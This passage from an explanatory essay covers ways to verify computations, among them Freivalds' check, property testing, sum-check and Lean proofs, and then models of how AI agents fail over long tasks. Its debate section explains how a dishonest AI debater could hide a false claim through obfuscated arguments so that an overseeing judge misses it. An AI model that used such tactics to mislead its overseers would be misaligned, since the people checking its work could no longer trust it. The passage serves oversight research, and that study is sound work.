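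In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C without computing AB. In its simplest version, the checker picks a list x of n random zeros and ones, multiplies B by x, and multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by x. If C is AB, the two answers must be equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n^2 multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n^2, or 300 million when n is 10,000.

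Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 in place of 50. With x = (1, 1), multiplying by B gives (11, 15), and multiplying that by A gives (41, 93). Multiplying x by C gives (41, 94), so the check catches the error. With x = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the error. The wrong entry affects the result only when the second number in x is 1, which happens half the time.

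The same limit holds for any wrong product. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the random number that multiplies it from 0 to 1, with the other random numbers fixed, changes the gap between the two answers in that row, so the gap can't be zero both times. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2 per round, and at most 1/2^k after k rounds with fresh random numbers. Twenty rounds bring it below one in a million and take less than a hundredth of the work of multiplying the matrices.

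This limit doesn't depend on the reliability of the system that produced C. Even if 99 of every 100 products sent for checking were wrong, about one in 10,000 of the accepted ones would be, well within the limit of one in 2,000. The rule of three gives no such assurance, because it applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Freivalds' check works for every pair of matrices, including any an adversary might choose, because the only randomness is in the numbers the checker draws.

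Thaler's version needs only one round. The checker picks a single random number r, uses the list 1, r, r^2, ... in place of zeros and ones, and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. This treats each row of C as the coefficients of a polynomial and compares its value at r with the value for the true row. Two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 agree at no more than n − 1 points, so a wrong product passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For n = 10,000 and a prime near 10^18, that is about one in 100 trillion.

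Turning a list into a polynomial spreads a single error over almost every point. The lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place, so someone comparing one entry at random would miss the difference two times in three. Used as coefficients, the lists give the polynomials 2 + x + x^2 and 2 + x. Modulo 11, these have the same value only at x = 0 and differ at the other ten points.

### Program checkers

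Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed such checks for programs in general. A program checker tests whether a program's answer on one particular input is right, with less computation than working out the answer independently. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, give the exact definition. The checker receives a program P, which is supposed to compute a function f, and an input x. It may also run P on other inputs. With a probability of at least 2/3, the checker must pass P if P is right on every input and fail P if P is wrong on x. If P is right on x but wrong on another input, either verdict is allowed.

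If a checker has a one-in-three chance of giving a wrong verdict, running it 51 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to below 1%.

Some programs can return evidence that makes their answers easier to check. Suppose a program has to decide whether a network is bipartite, meaning that its members can be divided into two groups so that every link joins members of different groups. If the answer is yes, the program can return the two groups, and a checker only has to go through the links once. If the answer is no, it can return a closed loop with an odd number of links, which makes such a division impossible. In both cases the check doesn't depend on how the program found its answer, so it works equally well for a program that an AI agent wrote.

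Blum and Kannan also required a checker to run faster than any correct program for the problem. This saves time and rules out writing a second program and comparing the two. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the second program is likely to repeat a mistake in the first. The risk is surely greater when the same language model writes both.

### Testing a program against itself

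Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found that a tester can sometimes judge a program without knowing any correct answers. Their method works for linear functions, those for which f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). The remainder after division by 7 is linear if the remainders are also added modulo 7. For example, 20 and 15 leave remainders of 6 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 7, and 20 + 15 = 35 also leaves a remainder of 0.

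The test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and fails the program if the first two outputs don't add up to the third. In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Dana Moshkovitz proves how well this works for functions that turn a string of n bits into a single bit. If the program's outputs differ from those of every linear function on at least a share δ of inputs, each round fails it with a probability of at least δ/2 or 2/9, whichever is smaller. When δ is 10%, each round has at least a 5% chance of failing the program, so 59 rounds will expose it with 95% confidence.

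According to the notes, a more advanced proof raises the limit from δ/2 to δ, which cuts the number of rounds to 29. A tester who already knew the right answers would need about as many direct comparisons to catch the same program. The 29 rounds are enough whether the strings have ten bits or a thousand, even though there are more thousand-bit strings than atoms in the universe.

The test shows only that a program is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that returns 0 for every number passes, since 0 + 0 = 0. For the remainder function, Warmbrand describes a second test, which checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output, modulo 7. The program that always returns 0 fails this test on the first input.

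Once a program has passed, a user can get the right answer even on an input where the program is wrong. To find f(x), the user picks a random number r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). Suppose the program computes remainders modulo 7 and wrongly returns 5 for 38. With r = 15, it returns 4 for 53 and 1 for 15, and the difference is 3, which is correct. With r = 20, it returns 2 for 58 and 6 for 20, and the difference is −4, which is also 3 modulo 7.

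This works because r is drawn at random from a very large range, and sums that run past the end wrap around to the beginning. As a result, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. If the program is wrong on a share δ of inputs, each of the two runs is wrong with probability δ, so the corrected answer is wrong with probability at most 2δ. For a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, this bound is 2%, and taking the most common answer from several values of r lowers it further.

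Correction gives every input the same small risk of a wrong answer, whereas a user with a bad input would otherwise get a wrong answer every time. Warmbrand lists several other functions that allow this, including multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials. For all of them, a user can work out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs.

### Testing whether a list is sorted

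A tester can also check whether a large object, such as a program's output, has some property by reading a few places in it. This method, called property testing, guarantees only that the tester will accept objects that have the property and will reject, with high probability, objects that are far from having it. It can't tell a perfect object from one with a single flaw, because the tester would almost always miss the flaw.

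A sorted list is the standard example. Rubinfeld and Tam (2024), in *Lecture 13*, call a list ε-close to sorted if deleting at most a share ε of its entries leaves the rest in order, and ε-far otherwise. The list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7 is far from sorted because at least three of its seven entries must be deleted.

The two obvious tests for whether a list is sorted can miss even very disordered lists. One compares a random entry with the next. A list that counts from 1 to 500,000 and then from 1 to 500,000 again would have to lose about half its entries to be in order, but it has only one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, so the test would need hundreds of thousands of tries to find it. The other test compares two entries from random places. It works on that list but fails on a long list of swapped pairs (2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on), where each entry is out of order with only one other.

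*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) introduced a test that catches both. The test picks a random entry and looks it up by binary search, which starts at the middle of the list, moves to the left half if the value there is too large or the right half if it is too small, and repeats. If the search doesn't end at the entry's own position, the list isn't sorted.

In the seven-entry list, the middle value is 3. A search for 4 moves to the right half because 4 is larger than 3, but it fails because the 4 is in the left half. Searches for 2 and 6 also fail. Searches for 1, 3, 5 and 7 succeed, and these four numbers appear in increasing order in the list.

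Any two entries that a binary search succeeds in finding are in the right order. Both searches start in the middle of the list and follow the same path until they reach a value where they split or one of them ends. That value lies between the two entries or is one of them, so the entry on the left must be smaller than the one on the right. Deleting every entry whose search fails therefore leaves a sorted list. If a list is ε-far from sorted, more than a share ε of its entries must fail, so each search for a random entry has at least that chance of finding a failure.

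Catching a list that is 1% away from sorted with 95% confidence takes about 300 searches, the same 3/ε as in the rule of three, with ε = 1%. Each search reads about 20 entries in a list of a million and 30 in a list of a billion, so making the list a thousand times longer raises the total only from about 6,000 reads to 9,000. Rubinfeld and Tam report that any test of sortedness needs at least on the order of log n reads for a list of n entries, so no tester can do much better.

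A sorting program could still pass by returning the numbers from 1 to a million whatever the input. Ergün and colleagues therefore also pick random entries from the input and search for them in the output.

They warn that the guarantee is only as good as the definition of "far". For example, adding three links that form a triangle makes any network non-bipartite, so every large network is very close to one that isn't bipartite. A property tester for non-bipartite networks that ignored small differences could therefore accept every large network and still meet the definition of a property tester.

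### The sum-check protocol

The entries in a list don't depend on one another. The sum-check protocol is closer to long AI tasks because it breaks a large calculation into levels and checks each level against the next. A powerful computer called the prover, which nobody has to trust, does the calculation and returns a result. A weak computer called the verifier sends the prover a series of random challenges, then accepts or rejects the result.

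The claim is about a sum. Given a polynomial g with many variables, the prover adds up its values for every combination of zeros and ones. With 30 variables there are over a billion combinations, too many for the verifier to repeat the work. With two there are only four, which is enough to show how the protocol works. Let

g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y

Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct sum is 10.

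In the first round, the prover sums g over y only, leaving x as a variable, and sends the verifier the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8x + 1. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to the claimed 10. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, where the formula gives 41. The claim about four values is now a claim about two, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.

In the second round, the prover sends g(5, y) = 15 + 11y. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 15 and 26, add up to 41. It picks a random value for y, say 4, where the formula gives 59. No variables are left, so the verifier computes g(5, 4) itself. It gets 15 + 40 + 4 = 59 and accepts.

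If the prover claims that the sum is 11, it can't send 8x + 1, because the two values would add up to 10. It could send 9x + 1, which passes the first check. But two different straight lines meet at most at one point, and these meet at x = 0. At x = 5 the false line gives 46, and the true value is 41. The prover must now defend a second false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 46. It might send 15 + 16y, which passes the next check, but at y = 4 this gives 79, and the verifier's own calculation gives 59.

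A false claim at one level thus forces a false claim at the next, unless the false formula and the true one give the same value at the random number. The verifier can't tell which formula is true at any intermediate level, but it doesn't need to, because it can do the calculation itself at the bottom level.

With v variables, and no variable raised to a power higher than d, the formulas in each round can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier draws the random numbers from the p values modulo a prime p, the chance of an unlucky draw is at most d/p in each round and vd/p overall. The overall chance grows with the number of rounds, as it does for repeated risk. But the verifier can choose p, and each extra digit in p makes the chance ten times smaller with very little extra computation. An evaluator can't control an AI agent's error rate in this way.

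The table compares the two for formulas that are straight lines, as in the example.

| Levels or steps | Chance of an error at step accuracy 0.999 | Largest chance that a false claim survives, p near 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1 in 10^12 |

Few useful calculations are sums of this kind, but in 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended the protocol to calculations in general. They treat a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, in which each layer uses the results of the one below. The prover starts with a claim about the final output. Each run of the sum-check protocol turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has. According to Thaler, the chance of error grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with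 the logarithm of the number of operations. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work grows in the same way, provided that the layers have a regular structure. For a trillion operations in 1,000 layers, that work takes tens of thousands of steps.

The extra computation falls mainly to the prover. Thaler recalls that simple implementations of such protocols would once have taken trillions of years even for very short calculations. Better protocols are now practical for some purposes, mostly in cryptography, though they remain somewhat demanding to run. They also check only that a computation was done correctly. A verifier could use one to confirm that a data centre had run a particular language model exactly as promised, without learning whether the model's answer was true.

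### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

A simpler way for mathematicians to trust a long argument is to check every inference. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can test each inference against fixed rules. A long proof takes longer to check than a short one but is no less certain, because the kernel checks every inference, not just a sample, and has no error rate that could accumulate.

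AI systems are well suited to this arrangement. A model can make hundreds of false starts without harm, because Lean rejects every invalid inference and the model can try again. Yann LeCun's formula, in which one wrong token ruins an answer, barely applies here.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Mathematicians therefore could not have trusted the proof because it resembled earlier work, but they didn't need to because they had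 the Lean version.

A proof can also settle what happens at every size from a check at one size and a rule for going to the next. The function that finds the largest number in a list, and calls itself twice at each level on ascending numbers, is a good example. Let T(n) be the number of calls for a list of n numbers. A list of one needs a single call, so T(1) = 1. A longer list needs one call plus two searches of the rest, so

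T(n) = 1 + 2T(n − 1)

The claim is that T(n) = 2^n − 1. It holds for n = 1. If it holds for n − 1, then T(n) = 1 + 2(2^(n−1) − 1) = 2^n − 1, so it also holds for n. These two steps prove the formula for lists of every length without anyone having to run the function.

Lean can't check whether the statement it has proved is the one people had in mind. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979), three computer scientists who doubted that programming could become more like mathematics, opened a paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He put it to anyone who offers a precise definition of correctness that is supposed to match a vague, intuitive one: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" This is a minor worry for the Unique Games Conjecture, since the statement is short and specialists have studied it for over twenty years. A database or a compiler would need a far longer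 statement, and the people writing it could easily leave something out.

### What these checks can do for AI-written programs

People writing the statement to be proved would be most likely to leave out running time. If the statement requires only that a database return the right rows, the Rust copy of SQLite satisfies it even when it reads a whole table to find one row. Similarly, a checker that confirms a compiled program does what its source code specifies will accept a slow translation as readily as a fast one. A proof can cover running time, as the one about T(n) does, but only if someone states a limit and the program is simple enough for a person or a model to prove that it stays within that limit.

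Property testing may also ignore defects that affect few inputs, even though such defects can cause most of the harm. In the version of SQLite that Claude's C Compiler produced, one of the benchmark's 42 operations, the NOT IN query, took about 99% of the running time. That query was 2.4% of the operations, so a tester who allowed 5% of them to be bad would have had to count the program as close to correct.

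One remedy is to measure how far a program is from correct by the share of running time it spends on bad operations. The same program would then be 99% away from correct, and a random moment of the run would almost certainly fall within the slow query. However, this method requires someone to run the large job first.

The methods that rely on algebra are the hardest to transfer to AI output. Freivalds' check works because multiplying by B and then by A gives the same result as multiplying by AB. Self-correction works because the answer for one input follows from the answers for two random inputs. No such equation links the quality of one essay to the quality of two others, and a user can't recover the result of a slow database query from two random queries.

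The outputs of many programs should satisfy some equation. For example, leaving aside null values, each row of a table has a value that either occurs in a second table or doesn't. An IN query that selects the rows with a match and a NOT IN query that selects the rest should therefore together return every row exactly once. A tester can check this on a table of any size without a reference answer. The check doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a row could end up in the wrong group, but it catches missing and duplicate rows.

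Comparing the two queries' running times would have revealed more in this case. Both queries have to determine the same thing for each row, so they should take similar times. In GCC's version, NOT IN took a little over twice as long as IN, but in CCC's version it took about 480 times as long. From that ratio alone, a tester would have known that something was wrong with NOT IN, without needing GCC's version for comparison. No theorem supports this test, and it would miss a fault that slowed both queries equally.

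### Debate

Most of the work people want from AI systems, such as advice, research plans and software design, has neither a formal statement of what counts as correct nor a convenient equation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a check that needs neither, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A human judge, who could not have answered the question alone, decides which system was more truthful and useful. Developers would train the systems to win these debates.

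Debate is meant to reduce a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose one debater gives an argument of 1,024 steps and the other says it contains a mistake. The critic names the half that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. As in the sum-check protocol, the judge does far less work than the debaters, and a false overall claim has to lead to a false claim in the step the judge checks.

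Irving and colleagues compare debate with proof systems in complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can settle problems in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Proof systems based on the sum-check protocol also reach PSPACE, but they rely on algebra where debate relies on an opponent who never overlooks a mistake.

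Early experiments were encouraging. In the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59% of the digits from random pixels and 89% when two debaters with opposing answers chose the pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But a debater can expose an opponent's misrepresentation of a story by quoting the text, whereas mistakes in a long argument are harder to expose because the debater may not be able to find them.

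Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this difficulty in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows an honest opponent that the number isn't prime, so one of the million statements must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and the opponent may have no way to find them. In that case the opponent can't tell the judge which range to examine, and a range chosen at random has about a one in a million chance of being the right one.

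The sum-check protocol avoids this trap because the algebra spreads an error out. A false total makes the next formula wrong at nearly every point, so a random number will expose it even though nobody knows where the original mistake was. In an ordinary argument, 999,999 statements can be perfectly true while one is false. (Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but for many questions there is no such shortcut.)

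In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose a debate method for tasks that have a step-by-step procedure. One debater writes down the result of every step. The honest opponent carries out the same procedure and points to the first step where the results differ, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent therefore does about as much work as the procedure takes, whereas the 2018 proposal could require exponentially more. If some steps rest on human judgement, which varies from one occasion to the next, the guarantee also requires that small errors in estimating those judgements don't greatly change the final answer.

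*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses the remaining questions, for which nobody has a procedure to follow. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Even if the estimator can't locate a mistake, it can still express the right amount of doubt about each smaller claim.

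The guarantee covers only stable arguments, those whose conclusion wouldn't change if the probabilities shifted slightly. The argument about the prime number isn't stable. If all million statements are certain, the number is prime. If each has a one in a million chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is only 37%. A difference too small for any estimator to measure decides the outcome. The same is true of any long chain of steps in which a single mistake makes the result wrong.

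## Does the risk of failure rise or fall in the course of a task?

Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones requires an assumption about the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment. In Ord's half-life model, this rate is constant. If it actually falls during a task, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, and agents will complete long tasks more often than the model predicts. If the rate rises, they will complete them less often than predicted.

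METR's 2025 results didn't quite fit a constant failure rate. A constant rate would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6. The agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate would predict from their performance on long ones. Errors in the recorded times for humans to complete the tasks may explain some of this. METR estimates that correcting them would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though anything from zero to 50% is plausible. If the 50% horizon stayed the same, a 20% rise would reduce a ratio of 5 to 4.2, and a 50% rise would reduce it to 3.3.

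### Weibull curves

A Weibull curve allows the hazard rate to change with time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The hazard falls during the task if the shape, k, is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as Ord's half-life model. Each doubling of the time already spent multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), so a shape of 0.6 cuts it by about a quarter and a shape of 2 doubles it.

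The table gives success rates for agents that all have a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Shape k | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (rising hazard) | 99.7% | 96% | 50% | 0.002% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 88% | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (hazard falling faster) | 78% | 66% | 50% | 31% |

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a shape of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A shape below 1 means that the risk of failure falls during a task. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues found also correspond to shapes below 1, with a ratio of 4 giving a shape of 0.82 and a ratio of 6 giving 0.63.

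In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard because the shape parameter in Hamilton's analysis was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that this parameter had hardly changed over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every stage of a task, not because it appeared to fall faster.

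The difference between people and models already appeared in Ord's 2025 paper. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. If the hazard were constant, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, and the success rate would be 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6%, an arithmetic slip.) A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.37 gives 22%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

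The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. The longest task the agent in the table can complete 99% of the time is 3.5 minutes if k is 1 and 12 seconds if k is 0.6. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, though he considers such horizons deeply uncertain. The two curves did about equally well when METR tested them on tasks left out of the fit.

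### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Zhao objects that these curves compare different tasks, so they can't show what happens within one. A suite that mixes easy and hard tasks will seem to have a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Demographers have known of this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose a suite has two types of task, in equal numbers at every length. An agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard type and eight hours on the easy type.

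| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Easy tasks | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Average of both | 71% | 55% | 38% | 25% |
| Constant hazard fitted to the 1-hour average | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. A Weibull curve drawn through its first and last values has a shape of 0.67, well within Hamilton's range. The 50% horizon is 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon is 37 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Yet the agent's risk of failure on a given task never falls as it works. By the later hours it has failed most of the hard tasks, so almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones.

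Zhao proves that this can happen generally. If the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, METR's curve could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. A mixture can therefore produce the ratios of 4 to 6 that seemed to rule out a constant hazard. Zhao also considers tasks whose hazards follow the same pattern over time but differ in overall level. For these tasks, the shape fitted to the whole suite is only a lower limit on the shape within a task, so a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises.

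METR's tasks clearly differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If success depended only on task length and chance, the figure would have been about 60%.

The same problem appears in other studies of AI agents. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by coding agents, in which longer runs were more likely to fail, but the correlation reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Researchers have also tried to predict from a run's early steps whether it will fail. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the reported accuracy of such predictions comes almost entirely from comparing runs of different tasks. When runs of the same task are compared, early predictions of which ones will fail are barely better than chance.

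The cause of the curve's shape doesn't matter to someone who only wants the average success rate on a new batch of similar tasks, but it does matter for a particular kind of work. In the invented suite, eight-hour tasks have an average success rate of 25%, but no single task has a 25% chance. From that average, a company whose work resembled the hard type would expect one success in four, but it would get one in 256. The cause also affects what can be inferred from an agent's progress. Four hours without a mistake would be good evidence that the task is of the easy type, but the fifth hour would be no safer than the first.

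### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice helps to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long. This holds for each type of task separately, so it also holds for any mixture. In the invented suite, the chance that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed is 6% for a hard task and 71% for an easy one. The average is 38%, the same as the average success rate for a single run of a four-hour task.

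If the hazard rises within a task, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, and two runs are equivalent to one run of a task less than twice as long. If it falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long. For a Weibull hazard, the chance of completing a task of difficulty z is

exp(−z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. Two runs double the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k), whatever z is. An evaluator can therefore find the single-run length that matches the success rate of pairs, divide it by the original length, and solve for k. A ratio of 1.4 means a shape of about 2, and a ratio of 4 means a shape of 0.5.

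Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs from its older and newer suites. For GPT-5 on the newer suite, two runs were equivalent to one run of a task about 1.4 times as long. The estimated shapes ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 for the ten leading models on that suite and from 2.2 to 4.1 for the five on the older suite. The 95% intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard for nine of the ten and all five. No interval in the main analyses was entirely within the range for a falling hazard.

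Other researchers have reached similar results from the same data. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, whereas it would be four times as long if the hazard were constant within each task. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027. It uses repeated runs to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, without assuming a particular form for that variation. After correcting for the variation, it finds Weibull shapes above 1.

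These estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Runs launched together may fail together, for example because of a fault in the computers they share, and this would make the hazard wrongly appear to rise. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals still excluded a constant hazard for all five models on the older suite, but for only three of the five that could be tested on the newer one. When the newer suite was restricted to tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten models had a clear result.

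### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of k from these data would describe only how success differs between short tasks and long ones. To interpret it as a change within a task, we have to assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test this assumption because METR gives each task a single length, and its four-hour tasks aren't extended versions of its two-hour tasks.

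Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. At least three accounts fit those numbers:

| What happens in the 48-step tasks | First 24 steps correct | Last 24 steps correct, given the first 24 | All 48 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises during the task | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| Risk is constant, but higher than in a short task | 77% | 77% | 60% |
| Risk falls during the task, after a bad start | 65% | 92% | 60% |

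Only the first account satisfies the prefix assumption. An evaluator who records only the final result cannot tell the accounts apart, no matter how many runs there are. Scoring the work at step 24 would show which one is right.

Zhao proves a general version of this. If an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, we can always treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one and fit a single curve to the final scores. The fit will be exact even if the early steps of the long tasks were much harder than those of the short tasks. Final scores can refute this prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when longer tasks have a higher success rate.

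The anonymous ICLR paper also notes that if difficulty grows as a power of task length, its estimated shape is the shape within a task plus the exponent of that power. An estimate of 2 could then mean that the hazard rises steadily during each task, or that it stays constant during each task but is twice as high in a task twice as long.

### The same steps in a short and a long task

To test the prefix assumption directly, Zhao used long tasks that began with the same steps as short ones. The model received a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply the current value by the next number in the first list and add the next number in the second. With a starting value of 2 and lists beginning 3, 1 and 1, 2, the first two results are 7 and 9. A 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, and Zhao could check every result.

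The four experiments each used 100 new problems, with eight runs of every problem at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, both with reasoning switched on. Zhao wrote down the design and the main comparisons before each experiment but did not deposit them in an outside registry. gpt-oss-20b made almost no mistakes in 24 steps, so Zhao followed a rule fixed in advance and tested it at 48 and 96 steps instead.

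In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. The table gives the drop in the share of runs that got every shared step right.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths (steps) | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
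| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, and 573 of 800 did when another 24 steps followed. Each problem served as its own comparison, so differences in difficulty between the short and long tasks can't explain the drop. Some of gpt-oss-20b's long runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures, but its accuracy would still drop by at least 22.8 points if all of them were counted as correct.

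For Qwen3-8B with recommended settings, most of the drop came just before step 24, where the short task ended. The drop was only 2 points by step 18. Over steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more results than a short one. To separate the effects of these differences, Zhao gave the models the long lists but added a sentence asking for only the first half of the results. Another version used the short lists with the same sentence, to measure the effect of the sentence itself.

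| Contribution to the drop (percentage points) | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for more results | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists account for the whole drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. The model may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, but it also wrote 1.4 times as much, and the experiment can't show which caused the mistakes. The row for asking for more results is less certain than the others because those versions also lacked the added sentence.

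The drop resembles what Li and colleagues found when they put several unrelated questions into one prompt. They attributed their result to models reasoning less about each question, but that explanation doesn't fit this drop well. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, Qwen3-8B's output per step rose from 144 tokens to 195. It fell only in a version where the steps were independent of one another, and then only slightly, from 54 tokens to 48.

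The experiments also directly test whether risk rises within a run. If the risk of failure at each step is constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Averaged over the problems, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 50 to 63 percentage points below that minimum. On 96-step tasks, gpt-oss-20b's was 13 points below the corresponding minimum. So the risk rose on this task for at least some problems, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

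The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, Qwen3-8B's failure rate returned to about its level on short tasks. This suggests that dividing a long job into short ones could help, provided each starts from a correct intermediate result. The new task also had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, so either could explain the improvement.

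When both effects were present, final scores exaggerated how steeply the risk rose. In the replication with recommended settings, Zhao applied the method from the anonymous ICLR paper to final scores from short and long tasks and got a shape of 7.45. Using progress within the long runs instead gave 4.20, which still indicates a rising hazard. METR's data could be misleading in the same way. The estimated shapes there are mostly closer to 1, so a smaller exaggeration would be enough to make a constant or even falling hazard look like a rising one.

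### What would settle the matter for realistic tasks

Zhao's task is arithmetic, and the two models are far smaller than the leading ones. In that task, the list doubles in length when the number of steps doubles. A longer programming job may well have a similar feature, such as a longer specification or a larger codebase, which would make even the first hour harder. Whether longer agent tasks generally start out harder is unknown.

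Existing agent benchmarks each lack some of the data needed to answer this question. METR repeats its runs but records only whether the whole task succeeded. *Beyond pass@1* comes closer. Its benchmark has 396 tasks in four ranges of length, runs each task three times, and scores three to six parts of every task separately. But each range contains different tasks, so no short task matches the first part of a two-hour task.

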